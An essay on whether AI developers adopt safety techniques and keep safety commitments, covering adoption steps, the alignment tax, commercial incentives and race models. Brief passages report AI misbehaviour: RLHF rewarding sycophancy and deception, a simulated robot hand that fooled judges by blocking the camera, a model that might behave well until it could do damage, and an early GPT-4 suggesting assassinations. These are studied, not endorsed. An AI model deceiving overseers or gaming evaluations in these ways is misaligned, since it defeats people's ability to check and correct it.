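# Do organisations adopt safety techniques and keep their safety commitments?

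## What it means for an organisation to adopt a safety technique or keep a commitment

In artificial intelligence, a safety technique is a method that lowers the chance of a failure or the harm it does. It may be a way of training a model, a monitor of its behaviour, or a test before release. Whether a technique protects anyone depends on the organisations that build and run AI systems. It depends most on the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies have also made public safety commitments, both to governments and in their own documents. Researchers in other fields studied how organisations adopt techniques and keep commitments before the question arose in AI. In medicine, the field of implementation science studies adoption, and political scientists have long argued over how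 much it means when states keep the treaties they sign.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It added that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is an expert judgement, not a count of incidents, but it suggests that a good part of the difficulty is in using safety methods rather than inventing them.

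### From a published method to routine use

Suppose that a research group publishes a method tomorrow that aligns advanced AI systems, meaning that it makes them pursue what their developers or users intend. Suppose also that it works. Before every system that needs the method has it, each organisation that builds such systems must get through roughly these steps:

1. It learns that the method exists.
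2. It believes that the method works, on models like its own as well as on the ones in the paper.
3. It thinks the risk real. A developer can accept every result in the paper and still doubt that its own systems would ever misbehave in that way.
4. It accepts the cost in money, computing power, delay or lost performance.
5. It applies the method everywhere the need exists, which may include internal prototypes that no customer ever sees.
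6. It applies the method correctly.
7. It keeps doing so under pressure, for instance when a rival releases a stronger model.

Medicine offers a model for dividing adoption into steps. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (Scott and Glasziou, 2012) describes the path from research to patient as a "leaky pipe" with seven steps, from the clinician's awareness of a finding to the patient's adherence to the treatment. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) used a shorter version (aware, agree, adopt, adhere) to review 11 studies of 29 recommendations. There were losses at all four steps, and median adherence was 34%. The largest loss was between adoption and adherence for drug recommendations, and between awareness and agreement for recommendations on medical management. If AI techniques vary in the same way, no single remedy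 will work for all of them. For example, publicising a technique will not help if a company already knows about it but is unwilling to pay for it.

Modest chances of failure at each step compound. In a hypothetical case, an organisation that has an 80% chance of completing each of five steps, independently of the others, has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing all five. At 95% per step, the chance is 77%. If ten developers each had that 77% chance, independently of one another, all ten would succeed only about 8% of the time, which matters if a single badly built system can do great harm.

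In practice the steps are not independent, so the result depends on which organisations fail at each one. If a fifth of organisations fail at each of five steps, the share that ends up using the technique properly can range from 80%, if the same fifth fails every time, to zero, if a different fifth does. Some overlap seems likely, because a company that takes a risk seriously will tend to read the research, budget for the method and check the work. A later step can also affect an earlier one, since a company that dislikes the cost has a motive to doubt the evidence. And a single event, such as a rival's launch, can reduce coverage, care and persistence together. When the steps are not independent, multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if each is a percentage of the organisations that completed all the earlier steps.

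Sometimes, though, independence is close to the truth. *Effectiveness of dissemination strategies of maternal clinical guidelines* includes a study from Uganda of a three-part procedure against heavy bleeding after birth. Staff gave the drug on time in 68% of cases, used controlled traction on the cord in 77% and delayed clamping it in 62%. They did all three in 34%. If the omissions had been independent, staff would have done all three in 33% of cases. If the omissions had overlapped as much as possible, the figure would have been 62%. These are parts of one procedure rather than successive stages of a decision, but the case shows that staff can do each part most of the time and still complete the whole procedure in only about a third of cases.

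### Adoption, fidelity and promises

The kind of adoption that matters for safety is routine use of a technique wherever systems need it. Health researchers often mean less by the word. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) defines adoption as the intention, initial decision or action to employ something new. It has separate terms for penetration (the number of people who receive an intervention, divided by the number eligible) and sustainability (the extent to which an organisation maintains the intervention). A developer that announces a monitor and runs it on one model has adopted the monitor by the paper's definition, but has only begun to adopt it in the stricter sense.

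Fidelity is how closely an organisation carries out a technique in the way that made it work in testing. *Process evaluation of a pre-adolescent transdisciplinary health intervention for inter-generational outcomes* applies a 1998 scheme by Dane and Schneider to a health programme. The scheme divides fidelity into five dimensions, including adherence to the recommended method, the amount that participants receive and the quality of delivery. These distinctions also apply to software. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Suppose that in a test the monitor reads all of this reasoning and a person examines every alarm. A company that later runs the monitor on a tenth of its traffic, and leaves alarms unexamined, has adopted the technique but gets little of the protection.

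Keeping a commitment differs from adopting a technique. A commitment is a public promise to do, or not to do, something specific about safety, and an organisation keeps it by acting as promised. This may require very little. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made a set of voluntary promises to the White House, including one about watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave 14 of the 16 a full score on that promise. Many of the 14 built no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark.

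An organisation can also adopt a safety technique without a promise prompting it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI was already using it in ChatGPT when the White House collected its first promises in July 2023, so OpenAI didn't adopt it because of a promise to the White House.

Many of the most important promises are now in safety frameworks, which are rules a developer publishes linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, a framework might bar the release of a model that can give real help with a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures in them are voluntary.

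### Three grades of evidence

There are three grades of evidence about an organisation: what it says, what outsiders can show it does, and what it does that it would not have done anyway. People making claims about AI safety often treat one grade as if it were another.

Statements are the easiest to study. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from all 12 would have scored 54%, so much of what one framework lacks is already in another. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell which is the case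 without independent audits. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them.

Evidence of conduct is harder to gather. Wang and colleagues broke the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. The average score was 53%. A zero meant that the search had found no sufficient documentation, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, but a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects them. The positive scores are also limited, because the study counted only what companies disclosed about themselves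 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The scores therefore measure conduct that companies documented, rather than conduct that someone else observed. Observing conduct more directly requires a developer to admit an outsider, either as an auditor or as an embedded assessor with continuing access to its internal models, data and staff.

Even if we knew exactly what an organisation did, we would still not know whether its promise made any difference. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem about treaties. Other scholars had found that states mostly comply with their agreements, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly make ones that require little of them. They compare the mistake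 to that of a school board member who judges orchestras by counting wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals and play as accurately as those in the next district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier music.

In their terms, she should have measured depth, meaning how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two states that cut tariffs, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A record of keeping promises that required little change is therefore weak evidence that the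 parties would keep promises that required much more.

The scholars they were criticising, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, blamed most non-compliance on ambiguous terms, limited capacity and changed circumstances, and preferred consultation and transparency to punishment. Their explanation could also fit AI companies, whose promises are often vague. Compliance rates alone cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect high compliance when promises are easy to keep.

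Some of the White House commitments seem to have been easy to keep. All 16 companies report what their models can do, as promised, and Wang and colleagues remark that market forces clearly reward this. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September, and the researchers guess that the early group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

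Most studies examine only statements or conduct, for practical reasons. Documents are public, but training runs and internal monitors are not. To show that a promise changed anything, a researcher also needs to estimate what would have happened without it, using either the company's earlier behaviour or similar companies that promised nothing. Both comparisons are poor because there are few frontier developers, several of them signed the same promises at the same time, and their practices were already changing quickly. Even in health research, which has far more organisations to compare, two-thirds of the 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed were observational and about a fifth were experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among its evidence gaps how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments and how to get safeguards adopted.

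### The alignment tax, and three expectations

Much of the disagreement about what developers will do is about the fourth step, the alignment tax. This is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that comes from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. markovial and Dakara, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, describe the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

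Whether a safety technique reduces general performance has to be tested, although some definitions of the tax assume that it does. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" brings, and cites work in which RLHF weakened translation and reading comprehension. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues, had already found that a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made small models worse at two coding tests but made larger ones better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of later evidence, supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss.

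One measure of the burden of safety training, proposed in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), is how much usefulness a model loses on harmless requests compared with the same model without that training. This excludes weaknesses the model already had, but it also omits the delay, staff time and computing power that the training requires from the developer.

There are three views of how developers behave. On the incentive view, developers will use techniques that work because it is in their interest, at least where the tax is low or somebody finds a way to lower it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) says developers are more likely to implement a technique that adds little complexity and sacrifices little capability. The competition view is more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which safety work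 slows developers down, so rivals rationally do as little of it as they can. The internal view expects an organisation to miss its own goals whatever its rivals do, partly because of decoupling, a gap between formal policy and practice.

On both the incentive and competition views, developers will use a safety technique that is cheap and works. The views differ on how often safety is cheap, and on whether a company that pays for an expensive safeguard falls so far behind its rivals that it must drop it. A rule that binds every rival solves much of the problem on the competition view, but on the internal view it may produce paperwork, and even a cheap technique can go unused because using it is nobody's job. The most informative cases are therefore cheap techniques that developers neglect and expensive ones that a developer keeps after a rival has given them up.

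## The view that developers will use safety techniques because it pays

The incentive view treats an AI system that does not do what its developer intends as a defective product, and holds that companies fix defects that cost them money. Anthropic's founders often make this case. Chief executive Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that many early customers were businesses that "care a lot" that the model does nothing unpredictable. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a digest of a press report, quotes his sister and co-founder as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei argues that the way Anthropic competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. If buyers prefer the safer model, rivals have a reason to copy whatever made it safer.

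There is some sign that buyers care about safety. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits Anthropic's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. But businesses may buy Anthropic's model because it writes good code, and the founders have an obvious interest in saying that safety attracts customers.

Developers also have reasons other than customer demand to use safety techniques. People harmed by a model can sue its developer, and an insurer that expects to pay such claims has a reason to charge careless developers more. Skilled researchers are scarce, and some will avoid an employer they think is reckless. A large enough disaster could also kill the people who run the developer.

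For these pressures to lead to adoption, the developer must be able to see the failure and must bear enough of its cost. The technique must also cost the developer less than the harm it prevents. A simple way to write this is that a technique pays when

g + r × L > c

Here c is what the technique costs the developer, g is any commercial gain from a better product, r is how much the technique lowers the chance of a failure, and L is what the developer itself would lose if the failure happened. A developer that cannot see a failure will underestimate r, and a developer whose failures mostly hurt other people has a small L. The comparison shows whether a technique is worth its cost for society as a whole only if L includes everyone's losses and g includes everyone's gains.

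### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

In a 2020 talk, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or by helping a group of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making other kinds easier to align. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises both approaches.

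Suppose a monitor takes up a tenth of a developer's computing power. Rivals could all agree to run it, so that none falls behind, or researchers could invent one that takes up only a hundredth. The incentive view relies mainly on the second option, because each developer would then adopt the monitor without an agreement.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes beyond hoping for a small tax and argues that some techniques make a system more capable because they make it more aligned. It reasons that companies' financial incentives to build more powerful AI are too strong to resist, so the most useful safety technique is one that companies also have a financial incentive to adopt. Ideally, a technique would eliminate the risk of extinction and improve performance so much that no competitor could do without it. The post concedes that the idea is speculative and that no robust techniques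 of this kind exist yet. Its main current examples are RLHF and rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. As evidence for the latter, it cites OpenAI's o1 models, which did four times better on a test of resistance to users who try to get round a model's safeguards.

A similar idea is the "alignment windfall", an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its bottom line within 3 to 12 months. One proposed example is Elicit, an AI research assistant that breaks a task into small steps. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so most of the product's value comes from being accurate and easy to check. Companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, and start-ups rarely look far ahead, so supporters want researchers to find more windfalls and publicise them. The short time limit makes the category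 narrow, since a safeguard against a disaster five years away would qualify only if it also improved the product now.

Readers of the negative-tax post raised several objections:

- One argued that the gain belongs to a particular use of a technique. If the people rating a model's answers were told to reward only helpfulness, the model might become more useful still, and users already complain about refusals. The reply was that RLHF changes a model's behaviour far more broadly than by adding refusals, and that the gain in capability is integral to how it works.
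- Another pointed out that if a company can buy the same improvement more cheaply elsewhere, spending on alignment is still a tax. The post's defenders answered that alignment techniques may sometimes be the cheapest way to get a particular improvement.
- A third observed that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the first safe version of a very powerful system remained harder to build than the first dangerous one. The defenders accepted this.

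The last objection seems to me the most damaging, because the incentive view has to explain what developers will do about the most dangerous systems, and we cannot learn that from an average over all alignment work.

Even Dario Amodei, a leading proponent of this view, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Fortune, 2026). He could consistently believe that some safety work wins customers and that Anthropic does more of it than customers reward, but something other than sales would then have to explain the extra work. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety-first image reassures corporate buyers, but that Amodei's constant talk of danger might be part of the problem.

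### Why RLHF spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example supporting the incentive view. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 as a step towards solving harder alignment problems. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to at the time thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

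The method then spread to all the leading developers, including some that, according to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, hardly seem to care about alignment. The post quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that this kind of training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced some capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that the same method could teach a model to write better summaries and to decline harmful requests.

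Researchers disagree about how much RLHF mattered commercially. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet important to profits. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT caused a stir because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. A commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. In early 2023 Sydney behaved so aggressively that it looked unsellable. The comparison is weak because it relies on a guess about Microsoft's training, and because Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it.

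On either account, developers wanted a model that people would like using. Christiano thought that if developers had not adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well. This suggests that commercial pressure leads developers to use whatever method removes the visible problem, even if a safer one is available.

RLHF can make a model more commercially useful while also making it more dangerous, as GPT-4 shows. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. Guest and colleagues cite an outside tester, Nathan Labenz, who tried the earlier version while posing as an anti-AI radical. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the AI field and named them. OpenAI is not known to have intended to release that version. The incentive view can explain why, since one published conversation of this kind would have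 been a scandal.

RLHF's commercial gain (g in the inequality) was so large that a developer could have adopted it while ignoring the risk entirely. We can therefore learn little from its spread about techniques that bring no such gain, such as a test of whether a model is hiding its aims. For those, adoption depends on whether the developer believes the failure could happen and expects to bear the consequences. Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to favour work that reduces risk a great deal relative to how much it improves the product, because companies are more likely to neglect it. Their examples include methods for detecting when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way, and deliberately building misaligned models to study them.

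### Failures that nobody notices

Developers learn quickly from users and test scores whether a model has become more useful, but they have no such feedback on large-scale risk. Guest and colleagues point out that evidence about this risk may depend on rare circumstances and on real-world conditions that do not exist during development. A company can therefore respond sensibly to all the evidence it has and still spend too little on preventing the failures that matter most.

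A technique can also hide a failure. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists sycophancy, meaning insincere agreement with the user, among the results in larger models, and warns that the method can reward deception. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was being trained to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as if it were holding the object. Customers would be in the same position as those judges, so the market would reward the appearance of alignment. Guest and colleagues note that work that merely looks helpful may be easier or cheaper for a developer than work that is helpful.

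Christiano replies that leaving superficial problems unfixed would probably not push companies into deeper solutions, since they would find another quick fix. He also argues that RLHF helps researchers produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which they can then study. These arguments are a good defence of research on RLHF. They give less support to the claim that companies will adopt deeper solutions once they exist, because customers who cannot tell a deeper solution from a quick fix have no reason to pay extra for the deeper solution.

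The difficulty grows as AI systems become more capable. People can judge whether a short answer is polite, but they cannot reliably check a plan or a large body of code written by a system much more able than they are. Holders of the incentive view can answer that businesses will still notice when ordinary errors make such code fail. But if a model behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious damage, customers would have no reason to complain before then.

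### Harm that falls on outsiders

A developer that sees a danger may still have too little financial reason to prevent it, because it would bear only part of the cost. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball in which somebody uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. Anthropic cannot lose more than it has, so the threat of being sued for the other $4.2 trillion has no effect on it. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes if doing so costs them anything now. Baker accepts the structure of the argument but calls "little incentive" imprecise, because companies do have some.

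On Ball's figures, a safeguard that lowers the chance of the attack by a tenth of a percentage point and does nothing for sales is worth $800 million to the company (0.001 × $800 billion) and $5 billion to the world as a whole. If it costs $2 billion, the company loses by adopting it, although the world would gain. Insurance does not remove the problem, because an insurer's ability to pay is also limited. The incentive view is much stronger for smaller failures, such as a leak of customer data, where the company could pay for all of the damage and expects to have to.

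Partial progress can even make matters worse. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose the losses are the same as before, and that releasing a model would earn the developer $80 billion and bring society as a whole $200 billion. The developer gains from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 4%. At 15%, the developer withholds the model out of self-interest. If a new alignment technique cuts the risk to 7%, the developer releases it, and society faces an expected loss of $350 billion for a gain of $200 billion. The developer has adopted a technique that works, as the incentive view predicts, but people are in more danger than when the model was withheld.

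Executives could die in a catastrophe their company caused, which brings the developer's interests closer to society's. But this motivates them only if they think the danger is real, and it does not make them take other people's lives into account. The incentive is weaker still when the harm would come long after the benefits. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* contrasts pollution that brings benefits now and harm later with a roof that its owner knows will fail in ten years. The owner has a reason to repair the roof early because they will bear the loss themselves.

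### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that society would make developers bear the costs of safety techniques. He expected people to show little interest in very powerful AI at first and then respond intensely within weeks, as they did with covid. Journalists, employees, company boards and national security officials would all demand assurance that a system was safe. No regulator would approve a drug with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and he thought that developers would not be allowed to deploy an AI system with that risk either. A company might then be unable to sell its most powerful system unless it could align it. He concluded that even someone who cared only about winning the AI race should invest far more in alignment.

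This argument goes further than the ordinary commercial one, because it does not depend on customers detecting the danger or courts making the developer pay for it. It also raises the standard of proof. Aschenbrenner thought the public would not accept "probably not" as an answer to whether a system would go out of control, so developers would need a solution that experts broadly agreed would work.

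However, his prediction holds only if experts recognise the danger, officials listen to them, and those officials have the power to stop a release. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* casts doubt on this by arguing that politicians, like polluters, tend to put off costly measures whose benefits arrive after they have left office. Aschenbrenner himself expected the response to be clumsy and accepted that it might be wholly ineffective. An alarmed public might also settle for a reassuring test result, in which case developers could still use techniques that only make a model look aligned.

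Pressure on deployment also affects only the systems that a developer wants to deploy. A company can use a model for its own research for months without asking anyone's permission, and Guest and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous even during training or limited use.

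## The view that competition leaves safety techniques unused

A developer may believe that a safety technique works and want to use it, but leave it out because of what it expects its rivals to do. On the competition view, this is the main reason to expect good techniques to go unused. The cost of a technique (c in the earlier inequality) then includes staff, computing power and any loss from delay. If the technique delays a model by three months, the developer loses whatever a rival gains by releasing a comparable model first.

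### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of building a successful system and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

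A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than any team could gain by dropping its precautions.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning, but its own lack of precautions can cause a disaster only if it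 wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

The race becomes more dangerous if every team knows how capable all the others are. The strongest team then wins, and it takes only the precautions that its lead over the second team allows. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. More teams can also make the race safer, but only if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. When µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

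In other models, developers' ignorance of their rivals' progress does not reliably make the race safer. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites research in which a developer that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, and other research in which a developer that learns it is far behind gives up the race.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that safety always slows a team down. A technique with no alignment tax would not lower a team's score, so every team would use it. Their model therefore applies only to techniques that slow a team down, and it does not show how many techniques do.

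### An example with two firms

Suppose, using invented numbers, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides whether to use or skip a safety technique. If both use it or both skip it, each wins half the time. If only one skips it, that firm wins 70% of the time because it finishes sooner. The winner causes a disaster 10% of the time if it skipped the technique, and never if it used it. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each firm 100.

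If both firms are careful, each can expect 50. A firm that skips alone wins and keeps the prize 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9) and causes a disaster 7% of the time, so it can expect 63 − 7 = 56. Its careful rival wins 30% of the time but suffers from the same disasters, so it can expect 30 − 7 = 23. If both skip, each can expect 45 − 10 = 35.

Each firm therefore does better by skipping, whatever its rival does. It gets 56 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 35 instead of 23 if the rival skips. So both firms skip and get 35 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had been careful.

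Changing one number can change the result:

| Assumptions | Both careful | Skips alone | Careful alone | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone skipper wins 70%, disaster costs each firm 100 | 50 | 56 | 23 | 35 |
| Lone skipper wins 52%, disaster costs each firm 100 | 50 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 35 |
| Lone skipper wins 70%, disaster costs each firm 300 | 50 | 42 | 9 | 15 |

If a firm that skips the technique while its rival does not wins only 52% of the time, each firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. If that firm still wins 70% of the time but a disaster costs each firm 300, a firm does best by doing whatever its rival does, so two careful firms will stay careful and two firms that skip will keep skipping. The dispute about competition is therefore largely about how much of a lead a developer gains by skipping a technique, how much harm it expects to bear, and how much it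 trusts its rivals.

### The lead gained by skipping

In the example with a disaster cost of 100, a firm will skip the safety technique regardless of what its rival does only if a firm that skips it alone wins more than 62.5% of the time. If that figure is below about 59%, the firm will use the technique regardless of what its rival does. A monitor that adds 1% to running costs is unlikely to change a developer's chances of winning that much, but a test that delays a model by half a year might.

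*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for how a head start affects a company's odds of commercial leadership. Among three companies, one that arrives a year before two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A company that arrives a month late still wins 32% of the time, but one that arrives a year late wins only 17%. A developer could therefore adopt any single technique that takes a few weeks with little effect on its odds, but perhaps not a dozen of them. However, Gan did not measure how strongly the market rewards early arrival, and instead chose the strength that would make competing companies put half of their computing power into capability research. The formula therefore assumes intense competition.

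Being first may also bring little advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies that enter a market later can use the leader's research and know more about what customers want. They analyse the more pessimistic case, where arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Competitors also gain less from cutting safety if luck largely decides who wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, includes a measure of technological uncertainty. If one of two equally capable countries races while the other pauses, and the racer cuts safety as much as the paper assumes, the racer wins 82% of the time when uncertainty is 0.1, but only 54% when it is 1.

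### The harm a developer expects to bear

Suppose that a firm wins 70% of the time if it skips safety and its rival does not. If each firm loses less than about 186 in a disaster, it does better by skipping safety, whatever its rival does. If the loss is above 500, taking care is always the better choice. Between those values, each firm does best by copying the other.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model where two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race, and self-interested firms can keep to a safe pace without government intervention. At intermediate levels, either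 outcome is possible. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or the firms are more patient.

This is the best theoretical reply to the claim that competition always defeats safety, but it works only if firms recognise the danger. Suppose a disaster would cost a firm 300, but the firm believes that skipping a safety technique causes one only 1% of the time. It then expects 67 if it alone skips the technique and 50 if both it and its rival are careful, so it skips. The reply is also weakened because a company cannot lose more than it has, as in Dean Ball's example of the cyberattack.

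In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving it has negative expected value. A firm that stays out still faces the danger, since a rival may build the system anyway. In the same model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

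### Trust between rivals

When a disaster costs 300 in the two-firm example, a firm should be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 43% chance that its rival will be careful too. With the original cost of 100, trust makes no difference, because even a firm certain that its rival would be careful could gain 6 by not being careful itself.

Askell and her co-authors, who were then at OpenAI, describe five conditions that make cooperation more likely. In terms of the example, they are:

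- a high chance that the rival will be careful
- a high payoff when both are careful (50 in the original example)
- a small loss from being careful alone (which brings 23)
- a small gain from skipping alone (which brings 56)
- a low payoff when both skip (35)

A law that fined any firm for skipping would reduce the last two payoffs. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made it expensive to sell an unsafe drug.

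They also point out that real companies can cooperate to different degrees, may cut safety without meaning to, and may find it hard to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. But companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against those that break agreements. Very rapid progress would weaken this advantage, because a company far enough ahead would have little to fear from retaliation.

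Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and his co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot react. AI developers release systems repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has repeated choices, seems the better guide. It supports letting outsiders see what developers have built internally.

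Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

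In analyses not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. This fits the idea that distrust spreads, but it needs to be tested in a new study. Also, only the player who took the risk bore it, and the players were individuals rather than companies with boards and safety staff.

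### Whether developers would give AI labour to alignment

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to rely on AI systems to help align more capable ones. Once a system can do research about as well as a person, a developer could run many copies of it to work on alignment. Critics doubt that a developer in a race would do this. They point out that AI companies already employ many human researchers, most of whom work on capabilities. If it would make sense to assign most AI systems to alignment then, they argue, it should also make sense to assign most human researchers to it now. Companies say they cannot do so because they must keep up with their rivals. When the first company has human-level AI, its nearest rival may be only a few months behind, so it could give the same reason again.

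One reply is that today's systems are far from dangerous and that developers will change their priorities when the danger is close. This is consistent with the two-firm example, where a greater expected loss from disaster can make care worthwhile. But developers would have to recognise the right moment, just when capability research would be most commercially valuable. Critics would find the promise more believable if companies had already started moving people to alignment.

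Another reply is that a small share of research labour may be enough for alignment. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on alignment, and then gains AI labour equivalent to 100,000 more. If 5% of that labour also goes to alignment, alignment gains the equivalent of 5,000 researchers. Alignment research could then speed up as much as capability research, or more if a shortage of computing power slows capability research more than alignment research.

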